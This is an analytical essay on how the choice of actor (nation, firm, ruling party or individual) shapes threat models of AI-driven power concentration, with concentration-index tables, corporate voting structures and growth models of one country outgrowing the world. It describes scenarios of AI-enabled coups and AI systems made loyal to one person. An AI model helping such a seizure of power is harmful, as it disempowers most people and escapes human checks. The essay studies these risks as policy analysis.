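# Nations, Firms, Ruling Parties or Individuals: Choosing the Unit of Analysis in AI Power-Concentration Threat Models

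## What these threat models claim, and what a unit of analysis is

AI-driven power concentration is the prospect that advanced AI will let one actor, or a very few, gain and keep control over everyone else. Researchers who worry about it write threat models, which describe who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what would stop them. They agree on much of how power could be concentrated but disagree about who would do it. Some fear a rival country, some a company, some a ruling party or government, and some a single person with a few allies.

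This disagreement can reverse a policy recommendation. Suppose a government is considering merging all the country's AI developers (the firms or state projects that train the most capable models) into one national project. The merger looks protective to someone who fears a foreign state, because it pools chips and talent. It looks dangerous to someone who fears the person who would run the project, because it gives that person control of all those resources and removes the domestic rivals who might have objected. These two people can disagree about the merger even if they agree on every fact about the technology. A safeguard is any law, institution or technical measure meant to stop an actor from gaining or abusing power, so judging one depends on which actor it is meant to stop.

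### Power, and when its concentration is extreme

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs adapt this definition in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), where power is an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. Unlike Weber's, their definition also applies when nobody resists, so it covers a company that meets no opposition because its chatbots shape what people believe. Neither definition specifies what counts as an actor, though a person qualifies and a corporation or country apparently does too.

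Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme when it meets all three of these conditions: AI lets a single actor or small group acquire the power, the power is enough to severely disempower most people, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse this.

The first is acquisition, meaning that the actor must gain its power through AI. A country or lab might build a capability lead over its nearest rival slowly, or gain one suddenly if AI starts improving AI. Someone might also take control all at once by hacking AI systems, making them loyal to a particular person or group, or seizing them by force. Unequal access to chips and data centres can also give an actor power. Power can become concentrated even when everyone has equal access to the models. A developer could sell its systems to everyone and still capture nearly all the income, and a government could combine AI with a security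 service that no one else has.

The second component is disempowerment. An actor could hold enormous power without reducing anyone else's, so Stead and Hobbs require that it use its power against other people, whether through politics, the economy, armed force or control of what people know.

Entrenchment, the third, is where AI departs most from history. Regimes used to end because a rival country overtook them, because generals or ministers defected, because workers and soldiers withheld their labour, or because the ruler died. Stead and Hobbs describe how AI could prevent each of these. A self-reinforcing lead could keep rivals behind, and loyal AI systems could replace the ruling coalition, the people whose cooperation a leader needs to stay in power. Automation could deprive strikes of their leverage, and AI systems that carry a leader's values could outlast the leader.

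This is a high bar. An old-fashioned dictatorship fails it because AI did not create it, and a vast AI fortune fails it as long as voters can still tax the owner. Stead and Hobbs mean global disempowerment, so a coup in one mid-sized country would not qualify on its own. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets a similar threshold. It describes a few people making all the important decisions about the future, and treats the seizure of one government as only a step towards that. Anyone who starts from a coup or a captured regulator therefore still has to explain how it leads to power concentration on that scale.

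### The two drivers

Nearly all these threat models rest on two claims about what AI changes.

The first claim is that AI can replace people whose cooperation the powerful used to need. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, makes this argument. People trying to take power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply, and the attempt fails when enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do the soldiers' and officials' work, refusal by those people no longer stops the attempt. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to count itself among the "many hands" such an attempt requires and to refuse as a person might, even when the request comes from Anthropic.

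The same substitution works in less dramatic settings. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Organisations like these have to recruit, pay and to some extent persuade their workers, whereas one that runs on AI doesn't need to persuade them. Democratic governments also depend on their citizens, who work and pay taxes, and so have a selfish reason to look after them. That reason weakens if AI companies come to supply most of the revenue.

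How far this goes is debatable. Competition could give everyone access to strong models and reduce some differences between people, and AI might make government more transparent or direct democracy more workable. 80,000 Hours also notes that people who suspect AI systems of pursuing their own goals may hesitate to use them in a power grab. It would be odd to rely on that hesitation, since it weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

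The second driver is automated AI research, which may turn a small lead into a large one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the basic calculation. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year because the supply of human researchers grows slowly. The amount of cognitive work AI systems can do was growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once the AI contribution is about as large as the human one, the growth rate of the combined total rises sharply towards the AI rate.

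That argument is about the speed of progress, but it also affects how much a lead matters. The paper estimates that the computation used in notable training runs was rising about 4.5-fold a year, that better algorithms contributed roughly another factor of 3, and that improvements made after training contributed a further factor of 3. Together, these are equivalent to training computation growing more than 30-fold each year. Using 30 as a round figure, a developer three months ahead of its rival has an advantage of 30^(1/4), or about 2.3 times. If automated research packed three years of such progress into one, the same three-month lead would give an advantage of 30^(3/4), or nearly 13 times. The lead would probably also grow longer for a while, because the leader would enter the faster phase first.

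A 13-fold advantage in effective computation may bring a much smaller advantage in political power. 80,000 Hours also allows that rivals might start their own acceleration within months, or that the feedback might die out. But AI has already begun to help develop AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies.

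The first driver, replacing people with AI, shifts power within an organisation, from staff to management or from subjects to rulers, and would do so even if every country and company had equally good AI. The second, a runaway lead, shifts power between organisations, from the second-placed country or firm to the first. People who find the first driver more convincing will tend to worry about presidents and chief executives, while those more convinced by the second will tend to focus on competition between countries or firms.

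### What the study of war has to offer

Scholars of international relations had a version of this dispute decades ago. In *Man, the State and War*, Waltz (1959) sorted philosophers' and statesmen's views on where the major causes of war lie into three "images". In the first image, wars result from people's selfishness, misdirected aggression and stupidity. In the second, they result from how states are organized internally, so that bad states make wars and good ones would live in peace. In the third, they result from the system of states, in which no government stands above the rest and each has to look after itself.

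Each image leaves something out. The first accounts for the influence of a vain king or a frightened minister, but human nature is much the same in peacetime as in war, so it cannot explain why war comes in one year and not another. The second accounts for differences between states but omits the pressure on them from outside, which can lead even a peaceable state to attack because it fears what a neighbour will be able to do in ten years. The third includes that pressure but omits the forces that determine each state's policy.

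More evidence does not necessarily settle which unit of analysis is right. Most English liberals blamed the First World War on Germany's militarist and authoritarian state. The writer G. Lowes Dickinson looked at the same events and blamed the international system. Waltz thought that each side's image of what causes war determined which facts it selected and how it interpreted them.

His practical point, which applies to AI almost unchanged, was that a remedy does little unless it addresses the actual cause. Reforming constitutions achieves little if war comes from human wickedness, and improving people achieves little if it comes from anarchy between states, though he allowed that both causes may be present. Waltz also asked whether an analyst had identified an adequate cause or had merely chosen the most spectacular one, or the one that looked easiest to manipulate. The same question applies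 to AI threat models built around a spectacular cause, such as a lone tyrant with a robot army.

Two years later Singer (1961), in *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations*, complained that his colleagues moved between the whole system, nations, pressure groups, elites and individuals as the moment required. He compared choosing a level to choosing a map projection. A Mercator map is increasingly distorted towards the poles and a polar map towards the equator, but each is useful if the reader knows where it is distorted.

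Singer examined two levels of analysis. Studying the international system shows coalitions, the distribution of power and how stable the system is, but it can lead the observer to treat states as identical and ignore what happens inside them. Studying nations one at a time shows how they differ and how they choose their goals, but it can lead the observer to exaggerate those differences and to see virtues in their own country and vices in its current adversary. Singer was thinking of American textbooks on the Soviet Union, but anyone writing about an AI race between the United States and China faces the same temptation. He added that only people have expectations and perceptions. Phrases such as "China wants" and "the company fears" are shorthand, and they sometimes hide the internal disagreements that matter.

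He accepted that different studies could use different levels, but his rule was to avoid switching levels in the middle of a study, because statements from different levels can't be combined until someone translates between them. For example, "The United States is a year ahead" and "the head of the leading lab can overrule its board" are both relevant to the danger, but we can't draw a joint conclusion from them without knowing whether the American government can access that lab's models.

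The vocabulary in this literature is loose. Moul (1973) used "level of analysis" and "unit of analysis" interchangeably and called that common practice, while *“Level of Analysis” and “Unit of Analysis”* (2007) reserves "level" for how to study something and "unit" for what to study. This sense of "unit" is the useful one for AI. A unit of analysis is the kind of actor that a threat model treats as a single decision-maker. It differs from a Waltzian image, which locates the cause, because it locates whoever ends up holding the power. The power holder need not be the cause. For example, fear between states, clearly a third-image cause, might lead a government to put its AI in the hands of one man.

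### Four units, one inside another

The nation is the largest of the four units, with everyone inside the border counted as one player. Amodei uses this unit when he compares a country with powerful AI, facing another three years behind it, to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He uses the firm when he cites the East India Company as an example of companies powerful enough to capture the state or take on some of a state's features.

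A ruling party or government is easy to confuse with its nation, and confusing them can hide who would be harmed by a country's lead in AI. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay critical of Amodei, highlights his concession that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by the Chinese Communist Party. Those citizens would be the first to lose if the party gained that power, but an analysis that takes the nation as its unit counts them all as beneficiaries of a Chinese lead.

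The last unit is the individual, usually with a few allies. A president whose military AI obeys him personally, regardless of the law, could attempt an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes state power using AI in place of the people earlier plotters relied on.

These four units are one choice among several. Onuf (1995), in *Levels*, observed that schemes of levels had multiplied so much that the problem had become choosing among them. Rose Hadshar, in *New 80k problem profile*, reports that some AI researchers see little point in separating human takeover from AI takeover and count both as concentrations of power, which would add AI systems as a fifth kind of actor. She also finds that people often work on measures that help against only one threat model.

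The bigger complication is that the units are nested, with people inside firms and firms inside states. Power can therefore shift to an inner unit while the outer one looks as strong as ever. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined a United States that still holds elections and whose voters are content because they are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs decide its foreign policy and investments. Someone comparing only nations would judge that this country was doing very well.

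Because the units are nested, a careful writer may also need several of them, along with the translation between them that Singer asked for. Amodei attempts such a translation. His plan is built around nations, and he wants democracies to form a coalition that outpaces autocracies in AI. But he makes membership conditional on safeguards against AI-powered repression at home, because the safety of a democratic nation's lead depends on the government that controls it. He also wants checks on companies, including his own.

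A fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours involves all four units of analysis. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research. Fearing that China will overtake it, the US government brings all American AI development under a council of officials and lab executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers, which quietly favour Apex. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated, so China has not overtaken the US. But a few executives could now seize the council outright, although they have no need to.

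## How the choice of unit changes measured concentration

Measuring concentration requires first counting actors, and the count is ambiguous when units are nested. A company with a chief executive, eight other directors and four thousand staff could count as one actor, as several thousand, or as a small part of a larger actor, the United States.

### When a group counts as one actor

*Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, is the best-known argument that a group can be an agent in its own right. On their account, an agent has some picture of how things are and goals for how they should be, and can act to bring the world closer to those goals. A company qualifies if its members organise themselves so that its official judgements and aims stay consistent and guide what the staff do. List and Pettit accept that a company consists of nothing but its people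 and their arrangements, but they argue that we can't work out its position from the members' opinions in any simple way.

Suppose three directors of an AI company must decide whether to release a model. They agree to release it only if it is both safe to use and secure against theft. One director thinks it is both, another thinks it is safe but not secure, and the third thinks it is secure but not safe. Two directors believe the model is safe, two believe it is secure, and two oppose release. Together, these majority views are inconsistent with the rule all three accepted. If the board votes on the two conditions separately, it will release a model that two of its three members wanted to hold back.

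Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, weigh all members equally, treat all propositions alike and still guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements. A group that wants to stay consistent may therefore have to take positions that most of its members reject.

Individualists reply that people did all of this. Weber held that only individuals act, and that "the state" and "the company" are names for patterns in their actions. Somebody in that boardroom chose to put the two conditions to the vote instead of the release itself, and that choice decided the outcome, so an individualist who studies power would want to know who made it.

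A threat model can treat a group as the actor if its members can block its leader, without settling whether groups are really agents. Predicting what the group will do then means studying how it makes decisions. If the members can't block the leader, the leader is the actor and uses the group as a tool.

Having the right to block someone is different from being able to. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The staff could block the board because the company needed their work. AI that does that work would remove their leverage, even if the company's rules stayed the same.

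The same test applies to nations. A nation is not a single actor on a question if a firm can refuse its government on it. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, which Stead and Hobbs call a warning shot, arose because Anthropic refused.

Even when analysts choose the right unit, they can easily draw false conclusions about the people in it. The classic demonstration is W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). In the 1930 US census, states with a larger share of foreign-born residents tended to have less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53). Across individuals, the correlation was +0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate. The state-level correlation was negative because immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was high. Similarly, a country can lead the world in AI while hardly any of its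 citizens have a say in how AI is used.

Reasoning from members to the group fails too. Five chief executives might each prefer to go slowly and still run companies that race, because each fears the other four. Interviewing them about their values would poorly predict what their companies do.

### One market, five answers

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Write each actor's share of the total as a percentage, square it, and add the squares:

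HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index reaches 10,000 when one actor has everything. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same figure. Since 2023, US merger guidelines have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, a threshold equivalent to between five and six equal firms.

In a hypothetical market, five AI developers hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of all compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models. The first four are in one country and the fifth is in another.

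| Who counts as one actor | Calculation | Index | Equivalent number of equal actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 90² + 10² | 8,200 | 1.2 |
| Firm | 30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² | 2,250 | 4.4 |
| Person, if five people share control equally in each firm | 5 × (6² + 5² + 4² + 3² + 2²) | 450 | 22.2 |
| Person, if each firm has one controller | 30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² | 2,250 | 4.4 |
| Person, if one person controls the 30 and 20 per cent firms | 50² + 25² + 15² + 10² | 3,450 | 2.9 |

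The chip holdings are the same in every row, but a regulator could call this market highly concentrated or well dispersed, depending on who counts as an actor.

Combining two actors with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, because it replaces *a*² + *b*² with (*a* + *b*)². So as long as every firm belongs to one country, an index by country can never be lower than an index by firm, and a higher figure is not informative by itself. An index by person can be higher or lower than the index by firm, depending on who actually controls each company. Putting the 30 and 20 per cent firms under one person adds 2 × 30 × 20, or 1,200, while dividing a firm equally among *n* people divides its contribution by *n*.

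### The AI supply chain, layer by layer

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated this index across the AI supply chain, from models back to the minerals in chips and power equipment. The July 2026 figures draw on usage shares from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models; counts of model releases from the research group Epoch AI; market trackers for cloud and chips; and industry bodies and the US Geological Survey for minerals. Where a source grouped small participants together, Akimitsu did not square their combined share, so each index is a lower bound.

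| Layer | Actor counted | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Firm | 19% | 1,149 |
| Cloud computing | Firm | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Firm | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Firm | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | Firm | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | Firm | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
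| Cobalt refining | Country | China, 79% | 6,241 |
| Rare-earth processing | Country | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | Country | China, 93% | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | Country | China, 99% | 9,804 |

Electricity has no index because the constraint there is a queue: a new American generator typically waits about five years for a grid connection.

Akimitsu concludes that concentration is lowest among models and cloud services, which regulators scrutinize most, and rises steeply towards the raw inputs. This conclusion calls for some caution because the actors in the table's second column change from firms to countries after lithography machines, and grouping firms by country can only raise the index. Gallium's index of 9,804 is based on grouping all Chinese producers as one actor, so it isn't comparable with TSMC's 8,100. Singer warns against switching levels like this in the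 middle of a study. The rise from 1,149 to 10,000 is not affected by this problem, because the actors in all of those layers are firms.

Models are the only layer for which the study measures concentration by both developer and country, and the results differ widely. Counting model releases by developer gives an index of about 490 in 2025. Counting them by the developer's country gives an index that rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure rests on only 23 models released by July, so 2025 is a fairer comparison. That year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones 68, and those two shares alone give a country index of about 4,000. The 2025 releases are therefore about as concentrated as a market of twenty equal developers when counted by developer, but of two and a half equal countries when counted by country.

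Usage data show the same pattern. Chinese developers had about 66% of OpenRouter activity in July 2026 and American developers 33%, so the index is about 5,400 by country, compared with 1,149 by firm. The usage and release figures are good evidence that the choice of unit can change the result five- or eightfold. I would not use either to judge who is ahead, because OpenRouter is a single platform and a poor guide to what the public uses, and a count of releases gives a minor model the same weight as a major one.

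The gap between firm-level and country-level concentration narrows closer to the raw inputs. Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, so counting by country raises the concentration index from 4,174 to roughly 6,600. The choice makes no difference for lithography machines, because one firm in one country makes all of them.

### Who controls the votes

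Measuring concentration by person requires identifying who controls each company. For a listed company, the obvious starting point is shareholder votes, because shareholders elect the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. Five of the main American developers allocate those votes in very different ways.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, its Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, while the public's Class A shares carry one vote each. Musk had 85.1% of the votes before the sale (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026) and more than 82% afterwards (JBizNews, *Going Public, Staying in Command*, 2026). Only Class B holders can remove him from his posts. Fund overseers observed in a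 critical letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), that Musk can lose his job only by voting against himself, so on paper SpaceX fails the blocking test completely.

Mark Zuckerberg controls more than 61% of the votes at Meta, according to a shareholder proposal in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* from PRI, a network of investors. In 2025, a human-rights proposal at Meta won more than 46% of the votes cast by independent shareholders, by its supporters' count in ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026). Even with all of the independent votes, the proposal could not have passed without Zuckerberg's support, because all other shareholders together hold less than 39% of the total.

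Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, together control 52% of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, according to a proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Each holds about half of that, so neither has a majority alone. Both gave up their executive posts in 2019. A threat model whose only individual is Alphabet's chief executive may therefore focus on the wrong person, because Page and Brin can together replace the board.

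Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, divides control between two bodies. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the board, which *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) puts at four of seven seats. Amazon and Google own non-voting shares. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the founders' voting power and the trust's power to elect directors cannot be added together as percentages of one vote, and that the trust has no authority over daily management.

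The founders' share is close to a textbook case of List and Pettit's problem, because seven people must produce one vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of them can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The share lapses once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. With exactly three left, two could direct 50.1% of the vote, so Dario Amodei, who now needs at least three other founders on his side, might someday need only one.

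The trust is a further check on him because its directors are a majority on the board that employs him, though the strength of that check is debatable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that is right, the result of the blocking test depends partly on whether the staff side with the founders, much as it did at OpenAI in 2023.

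OpenAI's voting arrangements are harder to see because the company submitted its listing papers confidentially in June 2026, as Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Under its October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. The foundation's board therefore has formal control, but Altman's return in 2023 is a reason to doubt that this would settle a serious dispute.

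To replace the invented controllers in the earlier example with these arrangements, suppose each of the five companies had a fifth of the world's compute (still an invented figure). The index is 2,000 by firm and 10,000 by country, since all five are American. Counted by person, Musk and Zuckerberg contribute 400 each, Page and Brin 100 each, and Anthropic's seven founders 57 between them. Counting OpenAI as a single unit adds 400, for a total of 1,457. The total would be 1,800 if Anthropic's founders always voted as a bloc. Neither total includes the trust, although it elects most of Anthropic's board, because the index can't represent someone who can stop a decision but can't make one.

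### Why a share of compute is not power over people

Even the shares can be ambiguous. Axios noted that SpaceX has a contract to supply Anthropic with computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month. Those machines count toward Musk's share in an index of owners but toward the share of Anthropic's founders in an index of users. Musk has no special vote at Anthropic, but he controls SpaceX, which could decline to renew the contract.

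A high concentration index also doesn't show what the dominant supplier can do. Akimitsu illustrates this with the standard result that a 1% rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by 1% times the input's share of that cost. Gallium makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost, so China's near-monopoly gives it almost no influence over chip prices. But China can cut off supply. It put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

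That power over gallium may not last, because refiners elsewhere could recover the metal from bauxite and zinc they already process. By one estimate, this untapped supply is five times current production. Nobody has comparable untapped capacity to make lithography machines like ASML's. The two layers have nearly the same concentration index, but the concentration in gallium would be much easier to reverse. Reversibility is part of what separates extreme power concentration from an ordinary monopoly.

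Shares also don't show how large the total is. Five firms with equal shares score 2,000 whether AI does 1% of a country's work or 90% of it, though their owners would matter far more to everyone else in the second case. Compute shares also leave out control of soldiers and police. A security service that runs a modest model on its own citizens' messages may have more power over them than a cloud company with a third of the world's servers, yet it would barely appear in any of these tables. A large market share can still lead to political power, but the index doesn't record whether it has.

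A majority of votes lets Zuckerberg choose Meta's directors, but he still needs executives and engineers to carry out his decisions. Stead and Hobbs compare a company's board and senior executives to the coalition a ruler depends on, and say loyal AI systems could replace either. If they are right, Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes will give him more power in a few years than it does now, even though Meta's filings will show the same percentage.

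## Nations as the actor

Threat models that take nations as the actors treat the United States or China as having one will and one interest, and leave out boards, founders and share classes. Anything an American company builds adds to American power, and "America" decides how to use it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) states this assumption explicitly, taking it from defensive realism, a school of international relations that models states as rational actors who put their own survival first. The paper criticises the argument that the United States should race to superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost every cognitive task). It adopts the assumption because that argument depends on it, and doesn't try to show that states really behave this way.

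The argument for nations as the dangerous actors has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will become the main source of a country's military and economic power.
2. A lead in AI can become decisive, so that the countries behind can neither resist the leader nor catch up.
3. Some states would use such a lead to dominate the others.
4. So either the right states must get there first, or no state may get there at all.

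Amodei illustrates the first premise with a data centre containing 100 million virtual geniuses. A government could put 10 million of them on military strategy, 10 million on weapons research, 10 million on drone manufacture, and so on. The same systems can do all these jobs, so a country that leads in AI would lead in many other fields.

The third premise is about intentions, which are harder to observe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, contrary to the usual view in Washington that a race is already under way. Their conclusion weakens the case for hurrying more than it weakens the premise, because governments change, and it would take only one government with a decisive lead and the will to use it.

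People who accept all three premises still disagree about what follows. Amodei wants democracies to lead, while Katzke and Futerman want nobody to.

### Winning by force

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead this large a decisive strategic advantage, one "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The obvious way to get one is through military power. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would require a very fast leap in military capability, because rivals who saw a gradual one coming would build their own systems or interfere with the leader's. They argue that the leap would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because no government can dictate terms to a country that can still destroy its cities.

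Analysts disagree about whether AI could do that. Some worry that it could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, thinks countermeasures could thwart such approaches and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. But a government that wrongly expects a first strike could still become quicker to launch its own weapons, so even a lead that never becomes decisive could start a war.

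Katzke and Futerman think racing to build superintelligence inherently risks war. A country could race without much risk of war only if its nuclear-armed rivals didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, couldn't tell how close the country was to building it, or believed they might win. If rivals don't understand what it would mean, the country has no one to race against. Hiding the project is unlikely to work, because its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would reveal it. And if rivals believe they might win, the race must be too close for either side to spare time for safety.

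### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could also come to dominate by growing until it produces nearly all of the world's output. Tom Davidson examines this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The leader wouldn't have to attack anyone or break any international norm.

Suppose a country that produces a quarter of world output starts growing by 30% a year while everyone else continues at 3%. Thirty per cent is the threshold that Davidson (2021), in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, set for "explosive" growth of the whole world's output. The ratio of this country's output to everyone else's starts at 1 to 3 and rises each year by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.262. If *s* is its share of world output after *t* years, then

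s / (1 − s) = (1/3) × 1.262ᵗ

The country passes half of world output when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 3 / ln 1.262, or about 4.7 years. It reaches 99% when the ratio is 99, after ln 297 / ln 1.262, or about 24.5 years. By then its economy is about 600 times its original size, and the rest of the world's has doubled. People elsewhere are richer than they have ever been, but their countries together produce only 1% of world output.

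The result depends heavily on how slowly the others grow:

| Growth elsewhere (leader at 30%) | Years to 50% of world output | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.7 | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 19.7 | 34.1 |
| 20% | 13.7 | 41.2 | 71.1 |
| 25% | 28.0 | 84.0 | 145.2 |

This calculation assumes a gap in growth rates. Davidson offers a reason why one might open up. Two countries growing exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the work people do, to change that. A country could then spend its output on more machine labour, which would produce more output to spend on still more labour. In his simplified model, each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, which follows Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting output and *k* is a constant.

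Suppose two economies differ only in size. The larger starts out growing by 6% a year, and the smaller, half as big, by 3%. The larger one's share of their combined output rises from 67% to 90% in about 14.6 years and to 99% in about 16.5. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output shortly after that, so the model can only describe the period before an economy runs into physical limits. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

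Davidson then raises four objections to his own argument. The first is that countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so if the United States tried to grow alone with 25% of world output, the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. A single country could conceivably reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose by the same factor, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%, close to the 70% Davidson gives. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

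No country is self-sufficient, either. America would have to rediscover everything the Dutch firm ASML knows about lithography before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third. But if all countries fell equally, the leading country would keep its share of world output and resume growing from there. It could also threaten a break to negotiate favourable terms, or decouple gradually. If its economy doubled every year, or eventually every few weeks, the loss would be temporary and small compared with the gain from permanent dominance.

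He worries more about diffusion, the spread of technology from leaders to followers. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training methods, and OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Rivals can also buy a robot and take it apart.

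Davidson expects a lot of diffusion by default. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell advice to, say, a German manufacturer, which would then build the new machines in Germany. The American government would have to block these profitable sales, making the country poorer for a time to raise its share of the world's future output. A perfectly coordinated country might do that, but the United States isn't perfectly coordinated. He suggests that the coordination could come about if allied democracies extended their existing chip controls against authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized the American government and used obedient AI to run it.

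A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks it overestimates diffusion. Once AI systems do all the sensitive research, the commenter argues, no employee will know anything worth leaking and no human spy can join the team. Even a small nation could then outgrow the rest of the world, provided it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or embargoed it. This is a good argument about secrets but a weaker one about products, because foreigners can still take apart any robots the country exports.

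The last objection is that forming a bloc to outgrow everyone else sets a precedent that could be turned on its own members. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join the original 51. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a single country, whose government can prevent half the economy from breaking away, or a bloc that shares an ideology.

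A dominant economy might lose its lead once technology stopped improving and others caught up, but claiming resources in space could make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would keep its advantage even if others copied its technology. Countries might instead claim space resources in proportion to their economies, which would preserve the leader's share without increasing it. By November 2026, the notes to a podcast in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) had put the potential American share of global launch capacity at around 99% once SpaceX's Starship rocket is flying. They also list possible responses by rivals, including jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites.

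### Export controls and a coalition of democracies

If the danger is that the wrong country will lead in AI, the natural safeguard is to slow that country down. Export controls do this by denying it advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Amodei credits these controls with much of the American lead and wants Congress to tighten them, naming two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH.

Controls on shipping chips don't stop a Chinese company from renting time on chips in someone else's data centre. The US Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also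 requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with an American parent company. The exemption treats the nation as the unit of analysis by assuming that an American-owned data centre in Malaysia will serve American interests.

It is still uncertain whether controls preserve a lead or only delay the follower. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a CNBC report that tighter limits on access to Nvidia chips could help widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models through 2027. Chinese analysts in the article concede that controls could limit access to computing power but say they may also speed up China's move to its own chips. Both could be true, with the gap widening for a few years before American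 leverage declines.

Amodei wants to go beyond controls. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making equipment with each other, deny them to adversaries, pool AI-driven intelligence and help defend one another. He wants membership to be so valuable, and exclusion so damaging, that less democratic countries eventually accept the coalition's limits on AI-powered repression to join. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends a looser arrangement, in which data centres and the chip supply chain are spread across democratic countries and many parties keep access to the best models.

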